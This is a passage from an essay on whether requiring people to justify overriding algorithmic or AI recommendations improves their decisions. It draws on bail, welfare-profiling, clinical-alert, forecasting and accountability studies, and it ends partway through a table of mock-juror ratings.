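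A stated reason could conceal a bad one. The Intercept describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and require money bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the magazine that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. No judge would give that as a reason, but researchers can see the pattern when they compare thousands of decisions. This is a reason to record who overrides which recommendations, even where the stated reasons are worthless.

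### Poland's typed justification

Poland introduced its profiling system in 2014 to sort unemployed people by their "employment potential". A client counsellor interviewed each person for a 24-question questionnaire. The software took eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and the counsellor entered the other 16. The software then assigned the person to one of three profiles.

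A person's profile determined what help they could apply for. People in the second profile had the widest choice. Those in the third, about a third of the unemployed, were excluded from the regular programmes, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed. People could not appeal their profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed one man who did not know that profiles existed.

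Counsellors could change the result, but they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning in green that it recorded every change. According to the ministry's figures, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a result at least once, but only 0.58% of profiles had been changed.

Those two figures are consistent. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. At a rate of 0.58%, a counsellor who profiled all 234 would have changed one or two profiles. So a large share of the staff knew how to override the system and had done so, but only very occasionally.

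Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this reluctance to the time it took to write a justification and the possibility that the ministry would check it. The first cause is plausible because the interviews were so short. In December 2014 they averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 13 seconds for each of the 24 questions, and by 2015 most took no more than four minutes. Even a two-minute justification would have made the average interview more than a third longer. One understaffed office was processing 60 to 70 people a day.

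The second cause is harder to assess. Whether counsellors expected the ministry to question their justifications would matter more than how often it did, and the green warning reminded them each time that it might. But the evidence comes from interviews and documents, not from a comparison between offices with and without the warning. A later study, *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), grouped the influences on Polish counsellors' oversight into four types, relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, so the justification box was one pressure among several.

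### Overrides that left no record

The 0.58% also greatly understates how much influence the counsellors had. They entered most of the answers themselves, so they could affect the profile before the software produced it, and they did not have to justify doing so.

Counsellors often had to fit people's circumstances into answers that didn't match them. One question, about why the person found it difficult to take up work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor told the researchers that for a homeless person she would enter "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another question was about what people would do to improve their chances, such as commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. Many would do so if the pay was good enough, and the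 counsellor had to turn that into a yes or a no within seconds.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some counsellors dealt with homeless people by making sure they ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. A person could therefore lose access to nearly all help for a reason that appeared nowhere in the questionnaire.

Company boards have similarly left a long-serving chair out of their compliance statements. In both cases the rule imposed a duty only when people took one visible action, and they got what they wanted another way. American pretrial officers have a comparable opportunity. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across eight jurisdictions and found that these officers, like judges, can override risk assessments. A judge may therefore be accepting or rejecting a recommendation that an officer has already adjusted.

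The ministry's idea of a good reason was also questionable. Its training materials told counsellors they could change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and his answers. An impression of someone's attitude formed in five minutes is more like a firm handshake, which can sway a judgment without predicting much, than a broken leg, which is a clearly relevant fact the algorithm lacks.

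Officials left the system's result unchanged in 99.42% of cases, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the tool worked well. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, examined the system's statistics and concluded that it failed basic methodological standards. They found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. Poland abandoned profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on data protection grounds.

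### When the release recommendation disappeared

American immigration detention provides a rough check on the Kentucky result. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains people facing deportation, also used a risk assessment that could recommend release. According to Albright, Hausman (2024) found that release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed the release recommendations.

The blame model predicts this result. An officer who releases a detainee on the tool's advice can point to the tool, but without that advice the officer alone is responsible for the decision. However, the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so, as Albright notes, nobody can separate the two effects. Officers may also have understood the change as an instruction to detain more people, which would have had the same result.

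The case is mainly a warning about the default recommendation in comply or explain. A government that wants fewer releases can change what the algorithm recommends, without forbidding releases or requiring reasons for them, and the officers will still appear to be exercising their own judgement.

### A supervisor's approval in Pittsburgh

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that scores reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The staff who take the calls decide whether to investigate. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and staff need a supervisor's approval to override it. This need for permission makes the system stricter than comply or explain.

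For a time, a technical fault caused the county's tool to display some incorrect scores, and staff did not know which ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff saw with those they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override needed approval.

These workers still caught errors even though they had to justify overrides to a supervisor. They had extra information from the call and the family's records, and the supervisor was a colleague who could discuss the case. A Polish counsellor, by contrast, had only a few minutes and gave reasons in a text box to a distant ministry. The result concerns a malfunctioning tool, though, so it is weaker evidence that staff improve on a tool that works properly.

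### What Chinese judges must explain

China would be the largest example if the most widely repeated account of its courts were right. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese judges had to consult AI on every case and give written reasons if they rejected its recommendation.

The Supreme People's Court's own policy is hard to reconcile with the newspaper report. Under its December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts, AI output is only reference material, and the judge makes the decision and is responsible for it. Users may also decide whether to use AI and may stop at any time, so judges can hardly be required to explain why they ignored it. The opinion came five months after the report, so the policy may have changed, and a national opinion doesn't settle what the president of a local court expects. Still, the opinion gives little support to the claim that China has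 a general duty to comply or explain.

Chinese judges have a narrower duty that is easy to confuse with a duty to explain overriding an algorithm. Under guidance from 2020, they must search for similar past cases in certain kinds of dispute. If a party relies on one of the Supreme People's Court's official guiding cases, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. The court is explaining how it treated an earlier decision by other judges, even when software finds that decision.

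Some courts also use software that compares a draft judgment with earlier ones and warns if the outcome is unusual. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes how Chinese courts have used this kind of analysis to monitor judges and standardise their decisions, and cautions that the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested. A warning that reaches a judge's superiors could put heavy pressure on the judge to conform, whether or not the judge must give written reasons. Its effect would then resemble that of the green message on the Polish counsellor's screen.

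### Why the rates were so different

Kentucky and Poland are the two cases where officials had to give reasons for overriding an algorithm and the override rate was measured. They differ in almost every other way.

| | Kentucky | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Reason required | A few words by phone | A typed justification |
| Possible reader | Nobody with power to act | The ministry |
| Who decided | An elected judge | A job-centre counsellor |
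| Safer choice for the official | Usually to override | Usually to accept |
| Way to avoid the duty | Hardly needed | Choosing different answers |
| Overrides | About two thirds of low- and moderate-risk cases, for the median judge | 0.58% of all profiles |

The two rates are not strictly comparable. Kentucky's covers only cases where the tool recommended release, while Poland's covers everyone. Polish counsellors had also supplied most of the answers behind the profiles, so they had less to disagree with. But adjusting for these differences could not plausibly close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

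Effort surely explains some of the difference. A judge only had to say two words, whereas a counsellor had to type a paragraph, which took up a good part of the next interview. But effort can't explain why some Kentucky judges followed the recommendation most of the time and others almost never, since the words were equally easy for all of them to say.

Blame better explains the two override rates. In Kentucky, the algorithm recommended the choice judges feared being blamed for, so overriding it was safer for them. A Polish counsellor was already safe if she accepted the software's profile, because the person being profiled couldn't appeal, and she risked blame if she changed it, because the ministry was watching for changes. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each factor contributed, but blame can account for both rates without assuming that judges are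 braver or better informed than counsellors.

If the software recommends refusing the electrician's loan and the loan officer approves it, any default will be on record under her name. She is then in much the same position as the Polish counsellor and will probably override too rarely. If the software recommends approval and she refuses, the bank will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid. She is then in the Kentucky judge's position, and "not comfortable with this one" will feel like a good enough reason. A credit manager who can read only some of the override reasons should probably start with those for refusals.

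## Does having to write a reason improve the decision to override?

Having to write a reason can improve the decision, at least while the requirement lasts. Doctors in Boston and Los Angeles prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics when they had to type a justification, but a year after the requirement ended they had lost most of their advantage over other doctors. Students who had to justify every decision about AI writing suggestions accepted fewer bad suggestions and about as many good ones. But hospital software routinely prompts doctors for a reason when they dismiss a drug-safety alert, and they still dismiss most alerts, often wrongly.

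### Antibiotics for bronchitis

Guidelines advise against antibiotics for flu and acute bronchitis because antibiotics don't work on the viruses that usually cause these illnesses. Many doctors prescribe them anyway. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large American trial, notes that most earlier attempts to change this assumed that doctors didn't know the guidelines. If they did know, more education would achieve little, and social pressure might work better.

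Meeker and colleagues published the results of the trial in JAMA in 2016. They enrolled 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices and gave all of them a course on the guidelines. They then randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of these interventions for 18 months:

- *Accountable justification.* If a doctor prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that didn't call for one, the software prompted the doctor to type a justification, which went into the patient's electronic record.
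- *Suggested alternatives.* The software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- *Peer comparison.* Each doctor received a monthly email comparing their rate of needless prescriptions with that of the "top performers", the doctors with the lowest rates.

Accountable justification closely resembles comply or explain. The default was not to prescribe an antibiotic, and doctors could depart from it without permission if they wrote a reason. Anyone who later opened the record could read it, but a colleague who found the reason poor could do little more than think less of the doctor.

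| Group | Needless prescribing at the start | At month 18 | Fall beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points, significant |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points, significant |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not significant |

The justification requirement had the largest estimated effect, but the difference was too small to show that it works better than peer comparison. Needless prescribing also fell by 11 percentage points in the control group, whose clinicians only took the course and knew that researchers were watching. A clinic that introduced the requirement without a control group would have seen a fall of 18 points and credited the requirement with all of it, which is more than twice its real effect.

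*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes an earlier pilot in which needless prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% within a year, but with no significant link between that fall and any of the three interventions. The pilot was small and could have missed a moderate effect, but something else evidently caused most of the improvement.

A doctor could also have avoided the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, much as the Polish counsellors chose their answers to get the profile they wanted. The pilot's results are somewhat reassuring, because antibiotic prescribing also fell for sinusitis and sore throats, which sometimes do need antibiotics, and for other respiratory complaints. If doctors had been moving patients they gave antibiotics to into those categories, the prescribing rates there should have risen.

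The trial measured prescriptions, so we can't tell whether the doctors thought harder. A doctor may have started typing "patient asked for them", seen how it looked, and cancelled the order, or may have cancelled just because it was quicker than typing. The difference hardly matters for bronchitis, because the default is nearly always right and an abandoned override is probably an avoided mistake. It would matter a great deal on a task where people are often right to override, such as the colorectal diagnoses described earlier.

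### After the prompts stopped

The researchers followed the same practices for another 12 months, covering 7,489 visits. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that needless prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among doctors who had been writing justifications. In the control group it continued to fall, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. Most of the narrowing came from doctors returning to their old habits, and the rest from the control group's continued improvement.

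Doctors who had received the peer comparison emails also got worse, from 4.8% to 6.3%, but they still did significantly better than the control group. The researchers suggested that doctors quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared from their screens, but could more easily miss that a monthly email had stopped. They also thought the emails might have made careful prescribing part of doctors' self-image. Debra Goff, a specialist in antibiotic use who was not involved in the study, told CIDRAP that people comply "when you know you're being watched".

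These doctors probably didn't need to learn anything from writing reasons, since they had all taken the course. The requirement seems to have worked more by holding them accountable than by teaching them. A bank that made its loan officers write reasons for six months as training, then dropped the requirement, should expect to lose most of the benefit.

Peer comparison seems an easy way to make the effect last, but it would be harder to use on loans. A low rate of needless antibiotics is clearly good, but an officer with a low override rate may just be accepting every recommendation. Angelova and colleagues found that the best bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. The bank would have to compare how loans turned out when each officer overrode the recommendation, which takes years.

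### Drug alerts that doctors override anyway

Hospital software warns a doctor who orders two drugs that interact badly, or a drug that could harm a patient with weak kidneys. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, and many systems ask for a reason. Researchers have reported very high override rates for years. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) observe in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that this has raised doubts about the alerts as well as the doctors.

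*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports the most worrying results. Over three years, doctors overrode 78% of 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. The researchers reviewed the medical records for 289 of these overrides and judged only 29% appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a patient whose kidney function had dipped only temporarily, which is a good reason to ignore an alert triggered by one low reading.

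*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* gives a more favorable picture of doctors' overrides. It covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011 at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant alerts had already been screened out. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 doctors with the highest override rates and judged 68% appropriate. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about one in six risked harm to the heart.

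Override precision, as the term is used for AI advice, was 68% in one study and 29% in the study of kidney alerts. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because different reviewers applied different standards to different kinds of alert. But doctors overrode the kidney alerts more often, even though they were less often right to do so. Asking doctors for a reason did not separate good overrides from bad ones very well.

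At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that the most common reason, given for a third of the overrides, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". For another 27%, doctors gave the reason that they would adjust the dose as recommended.

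Neither phrase explains why the alert was wrong. A doctor who promises to monitor the patient accepts that the danger is real and proposes to manage it, so 92% greatly exaggerates how often the doctors disagreed with the software. These entries resemble a company's promise to comply with a provision next year. "Will Monitor as Recommended" is boilerplate that the doctor didn't have to write, unless somebody checks whether the doctor ordered the blood test. A hospital could do this automatically from its own records.

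### Why the prompts did better than the alerts

The obvious explanation is fatigue, since people are much more likely to stop and think about a request they rarely see. The antibiotic trial covered 16,959 relevant visits during the intervention, or about 68 for each clinician over 18 months. If a clinician had kept trying to prescribe antibiotics at the original rate of 23%, the prompt would have appeared about 16 times, or less than once a month.

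The kidney study gives this explanation some support. Forty prescribers received more than 20 kidney alerts each and overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received fewer overrode about 70%. But the explanation is far from complete. Even 70% is high for prescribers who saw no more than 20 such alerts in three years. The average prescriber received about three alerts of any kind per month, which doesn't sound overwhelming, although some received many more. The 40 prescribers with the most kidney alerts may also have treated sicker patients, for whom the software's thresholds were less suitable.

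The quality of the default probably matters at least as much. A doctor about to prescribe antibiotics for bronchitis generally knows that the guideline is right, so an honest justification is embarrassing to write. A doctor who has correctly dismissed two out of three interaction alerts has learned that they are often wrong, and will be skeptical of the next one. That skepticism is reasonable for interaction alerts, but doctors may carry it over to kidney alerts, where it leads to mistakes.

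The way doctors gave their reasons also differed. In the antibiotic trial, they had to write a sentence about a particular patient that stayed in the record under their own name. A standard phrase is much less likely to embarrass a doctor, because every colleague has used it and a reader can't tell whether the doctor gave it any thought.

None of these alert studies compared doctors who had to give reasons with doctors who did not. The studies show that doctors still make a great many bad overrides when asked for reasons, but they don't show that asking has no effect. Doctors might have overridden even more alerts without the requirement.

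### Making forecasters ask for a change

Sales forecasting is closer to the loan officer's situation, because forecasters often have information that the formula doesn't use. Suppose a formula uses past sales to predict that a shop will sell 200 cases of soup next week. If the forecaster knows that the shop is about to cut the price by a third, raising the forecast to 300 is sensible, and the price cut is a broken leg in Meehl's sense. If she lowers it to 185 because last week was a bit slow, she is probably reacting to random variation.

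Forecasters make many adjustments of the second kind. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin found that companies adjusted their statistical forecasts far too much, and asked whether the companies would lose any accuracy by halving the number of adjustments.

Paul Goodwin had already tested some remedies in an experiment, which he described in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). Participants forecast series that followed a regular pattern except when a foreseeable special event disturbed it. Goodwin tried three ways of getting them to use the statistical forecast better:

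- The statistical forecast was the default, and participants had to make an explicit request to change it.
- Participants had to record a reason for changing it.
- Participants stated the size of their adjustment instead of a new forecast.

Making a request and giving a reason both led participants to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. Stating the size of the adjustment was less successful.

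The gain in accuracy matters because the experiment included both useful and harmful adjustments. If having to give a reason had discouraged everybody equally, participants would have made fewer harmful changes in ordinary periods but would also have missed the special events. Accuracy could improve only if dropping harmful changes helped more than losing any useful ones hurt. A forecaster who knows about a price cut can quickly write "price cut", while one who is reacting to a slow week has to write something like "last week felt slow" and might notice how little that supports the change.

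But an explicit request to change the forecast also worked, even though it contained no reasoning. So part of the benefit of a written reason may come from making the forecaster stop and do something deliberate first. A bank might get that part of the benefit from a button labelled "I want to depart from the recommendation", but it would still want the reason for other purposes, such as finding out about the hospital stay.

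### When people think harder, and when they make excuses

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on what happens when people expect to justify themselves to somebody. They found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect, or make bias worse. Tetlock later told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that being accountable "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good".

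Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically under rather demanding conditions. Before they form an opinion, they must learn that they will have to justify it to an audience, and they must not know what that audience wants to hear. The audience must care about accuracy, know something about the subject, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about how people reached the decision than about whether it turned out well.

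When these conditions fail, people who know what the audience thinks often adopt the same view because it is the easiest to defend. People who have already committed to a decision tend instead to look for arguments that support it, and may become more confident in a bad decision.

The loan officer who approved the electrician works under some of these conditions. The credit manager who reads her reasons understands lending and has every right to ask for them. The loan officer also knows when she opens a file that she will have to explain any override. But if the software asks for the reason only after she has clicked "approve" and told the electrician, she is likely to spend her few minutes defending the decision instead of checking it.

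She may also write what she knows her reader will accept. If the credit manager distrusts sad stories but always accepts a guarantor, she has good reason to write about the guarantor. *Do the Right Thing* found something similar in a simulated meeting with staff from advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to favour whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. This is particularly relevant because the participants were doing a version of their own job, whereas much of the earlier research took place in laboratories.

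A bank also has trouble choosing whether to judge an override by its process or its outcome. If the officer correctly believes that the electrician has an 8% chance of defaulting, about one in twelve such loans will still go bad. If the bank questions her only about those, she will learn to avoid any override that might lead to an interview, including the good ones. Judging only the process has a drawback too, because an officer can always follow the proper steps and still be consistently wrong. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging the process, but also warns of blind spots in that research.

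The 2026 paper *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* applies these ideas to AI. It predicts that teachers who expect to explain how they used AI will check its output more carefully if they regard the audience as legitimate and competent. If the audience seems symbolic, punitive or interested only in results, the effect may be weaker or teachers may become defensive. These predictions still need to be tested, but they follow from the older research.

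### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

The older research mostly concerned judgements that people make without a machine. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues began to study whether accountability would also protect people from automation bias. They distinguished *omission errors*, when people miss a problem because the machine doesn't flag it, from *commission errors*, when people follow a wrong instruction from the machine despite contrary evidence.

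*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that shows how strong the bias can be. The students flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid stayed silent during six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it about four times. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always correct. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

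*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy with two groups of people. In a later experiment, people made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000).

The result was weaker among professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in simulated modern cockpits and told some that they would be accountable. Being told this made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automated systems more and made fewer errors.

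Pilots are already responsible for an aircraft full of people, so a researcher's instruction may have added little to their sense of accountability. If so, a bank may see little improvement from requiring experienced staff to write down their reasons. The link between feeling accountable and checking more is also only a correlation, found after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both.

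Newer experiments have produced similar results with AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions, decline to answer, or get help from an AI that was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with access to the AI answered more questions but were right about a third as often as people without it. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people consulted the AI less, overrode it more and gave better answers, but they were still much less willing than people without AI to say they didn't know.

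People in those experiments became more careful when they had a motive to get the answer right, without having to write a reason. If the loan officer's bonus depends only on the number of applications she processes, requiring her to write a reason is a poor substitute for that motive.

### Justifying every decision about AI advice

The most direct test is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students on an American data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and a language model then gave them eight suggestions for improving it. By design, four suggestions were sound and four were flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended irrelevant data, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the last proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

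The main comparison involved 129 students. About half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the others also had to write a brief justification for each decision. This requirement is broader than comply or explain, under which people give a reason only when they reject a suggestion.

Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who didn't. The reduction was significant for each of the four flaws. Students who had to give reasons also accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the requirement made students better at rejecting flawed suggestions without making them more suspicious of sound ones.

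A third group got a single question with options to accept all eight suggestions, reject them all or accept some. In that group 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of the students who had to click on each suggestion separately. Only 16% of those who wrote reasons accepted everything, although the difference between them and the students who only clicked fell slightly short of statistical significance. Tao and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons had an effect beyond that of the extra clicks, which made little difference.

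That seems to conflict with Goodwin's finding that an explicit request was enough. But Goodwin's forecasters needed extra effort only to change the default, while the students had to click whether they were agreeing or disagreeing. An extra step may have more effect when only one choice requires it, but it can also do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

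### Poor reasons, better decisions

Most of the students' reasons were not very good. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they typically wrote something like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some repeated the benefits described in the AI's suggestion, and at least one student rejected every flawed suggestion with the same reason, "Not really necessary".

Even students who made the right decision often did so for a bad reason. Of those who rejected the suggestion with the false theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem with it, while 24 objected that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Of those 24, 18 gave no other reason. A student who rejects evidence because it contradicts their argument will make the wrong decision in many other cases, where the evidence is sound.

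So the decisions improved more than one would expect from the reasons students wrote. Most of the improvement may have come from the extra time students took because they had to write something. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two without. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad, but a hint alone would probably have made students reject more of the good suggestions too, and they didn't. The experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of time.

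The students also had little reason to worry about an audience, since the exercise was anonymous and ungraded, though they knew that a class discussion would follow. Writing a reason can apparently improve a decision even when nobody will hold it against the writer. The fifth part of comply or explain, the consequence, may therefore matter less for the quality of the first decision than for correcting bad decisions afterwards. It's hard to know whether the benefit would last once the novelty wore off, because the loan officer would write about 900 reasons a year rather than eight in one class.

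### How bad the AI has to be

Half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, a far higher share than current models normally produce. The share matters because people who judge each suggestion will always reject some sound ones. The table uses the students' acceptance rates to estimate how many of 100 suggestions they would handle correctly, by accepting sound ones or rejecting flawed ones.

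| Flawed suggestions | Accept everything | Judge each, no reasons | Judge each, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 out of 100 | 50 | 58 | 73 |
| 10 out of 100 | 90 | 76 | 83 |

If ten suggestions were flawed, students who wrote reasons would still do better than those who didn't. But they would do worse than someone who accepted every suggestion without reading it, because they would reject about 13 sound suggestions while catching six flawed ones. On these figures, students who wrote reasons would do better than someone who accepted everything only if more than about 19% of the suggestions were flawed.

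The calculation is rough. Students might reject fewer sound suggestions if they saw fewer flawed ones, and a writer may have good personal reasons to turn down a sound suggestion. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, though a fabricated reference can do more damage than a missed improvement to a paragraph. But its result agrees with the clinical studies described earlier. Better judgement about when to override doesn't guarantee that people should override at all.

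*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is an experiment, due to run until December 2027, in which people forecast demand for a product, some of them with an AI tool. It separately varies how much people trust the tool and whether they are accountable for its errors.

### What the successes have in common

Asking for a reason gets people to use what they know, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. In the antibiotic trial, Goodwin's experiment and the student exercise, people could tell good decisions from bad ones if they stopped to think. The doctors had the guideline, the forecasters knew which periods contained a special event, and the students could compare a suggestion with their own proposal. The requirement helped less where students lacked the knowledge, and those who spotted the false theory often did so because they already knew something about theories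 of learning.

The requests also came at the moment of decision, while people could still change their minds without embarrassment. Where the number of requests is known, it was small: eight in a class, or less than one a month in a clinic. It is less certain that having a visible reader helps. The doctors wrote for anyone who might open the patient's file, but the students improved while writing anonymously.

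The electrician's loan fits this pattern well. The officer knows about the hospital stay and why it matters, so she can easily write it down. A colleague who only had a good feeling about an applicant would find it harder to write a reason, and might notice that in time to refuse. The extra time needn't be a serious obstacle. In the student experiment it was about 20 seconds per decision, so explaining four overrides a day would take the officer less than two minutes, though many reasons that short would probably be something like "it's reasonable".

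## Does asking reasons only of those who disagree push people to agree?

Asking reasons only of those who disagree probably does push people to agree, though blame and managers seem to add more pressure than having to write the reason. In American experiments where a patient came to harm, mock jurors judged doctors more harshly for going against an AI system than for giving the same treatment on its advice. Former staff of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, say they risked discipline if patients stayed in nursing homes longer than an algorithm had predicted. UnitedHealth disputes their account. A push towards agreement helps where people override too often and does harm where they already defer too much.

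### What it costs to disagree

The loan officer can refuse the electrician with one click, but to approve him she has to write a reason and put her name to the loan. This is a *one-sided duty*, because only people who disagree with the recommendation have to give reasons. People with automation bias already accept automated advice too easily, and a one-sided duty gives them another motive to do so.

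Asking for reasons only when the officer disagrees also leaves the bank with about 900 written reasons a year and no evidence of whether she read the other 8,100 files.

Disagreeing with the software takes time and thought, because she has to give a reason. She may also be blamed later if the electrician defaults and somebody asks why she ignored the software. Even if he repays in full, disagreeing can bring her into conflict with her managers, because one who dislikes overrides may call her in to defend them or mark her down at her annual review.

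### How sure does she have to be?

A simple model shows how these burdens add up. Suppose a user thinks the software's recommendation is wrong with probability p. A wrong decision causes a loss of L, whether she followed the software or overrode it. Overriding also means writing a reason, which takes effort k, and a wrong override brings extra blame b.

If she follows it, her expected cost is pL. If she overrides it, she pays k for certain, and with probability 1 − p she also pays L + b. She therefore overrides if

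k + (1 − p)(L + b) < pL.

Moving everything that contains p to the right gives L + b + k < p(2L + b), so she overrides only if

p > (L + b + k) / (2L + b).

The table sets L at 100. Its last row adds a conflict penalty of 30, which works like a larger k because she incurs it with every override.

| Costs of overriding | Calculation | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 200 | 0.50 |
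| Reason (k = 10) | 110 / 200 | 0.55 |
| Reason and blame (b = 50) | 160 / 250 | 0.64 |
| Reason, blame and conflict (30) | 190 / 250 | 0.76 |

The step from 0.50 to 0.55 is arguably fair, since her time costs the bank money, but the step to 0.64 is harder to defend because the extra blame affects only her.

Blame alone can't deter someone who is certain, because she doesn't expect to be wrong. The threshold stays below 1 however large b becomes. But conflict can deter her, and once effort and conflict add up to more than 100, she will follow a recommendation that she knows is wrong. The total needed is lower if somebody else bears most of the harm and she gives that harm little weight.

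The burdens of overriding can also make her stop looking for mistakes. Suppose that properly checking a file takes 8 units of effort and always shows whether the software is wrong, which it is in one file in ten. If overriding takes no effort, checking is worth an average of 10 units per file to her, so she checks. Having to write a reason for each override reduces that benefit to 9, and she still checks. If each override also leads to conflict that is as bad for her as 30 units of effort, the benefit falls to 6, and she does better by accepting every recommendation without checking, which would make her automation bias a reasonable response to her situation.

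### When a higher threshold helps

Suppose the officer thinks the software has a 60% chance of being wrong on each of 100 files. She overrides it on all of them if her threshold is 55%, but accepts all its recommendations if her threshold is 64%. Which threshold is better depends on how good her judgement is.

| How often the software is actually wrong | Errors if she overrides | Errors if she accepts | Effect of the higher threshold |
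|---|---|---|---|
| 45 files (she is overconfident) | 55 | 45 | 10 fewer errors |
| 60 files (she is right about the odds) | 40 | 60 | 20 more errors |
| 70 files (she trusts herself too little) | 30 | 70 | 40 more errors |

Most of the bail judges fit the first row, as do the clinicians in four of the seven diagnostic studies, and having to give reasons only when they disagreed made Goodwin's forecasters more accurate. In such cases, pushing people to agree is a benefit. The objection is much stronger for the Polish job-centre staff, who hardly ever overrode a badly designed system.

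Raising the threshold for overrides is a crude remedy even for overconfident people, because it screens out overrides based on how sure people feel, not how strong their evidence is. An officer can feel surer after a firm handshake than after reading a hospital letter, even though the letter is better evidence.

The model treats p as fixed, so it also leaves out the main hope for comply or explain, which is that having to write a reason will improve the officer's estimate. Writing reasons seems to have helped the students who judged AI suggestions, but they had to give reasons for agreeing as well.

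### What mock jurors think of doctors who override

The extra blame in the model, b, is how much more harshly people judge a wrong override than a wrong agreement. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system advised her doctor to give either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed this advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

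In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a new American sample and added two German samples. The table gives the average ratings by 1,356 Americans in 2020 and 1,202 in 2023.

| What the doctor did | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose on the AI's advice | 5.77 | 5.45 |
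| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 |
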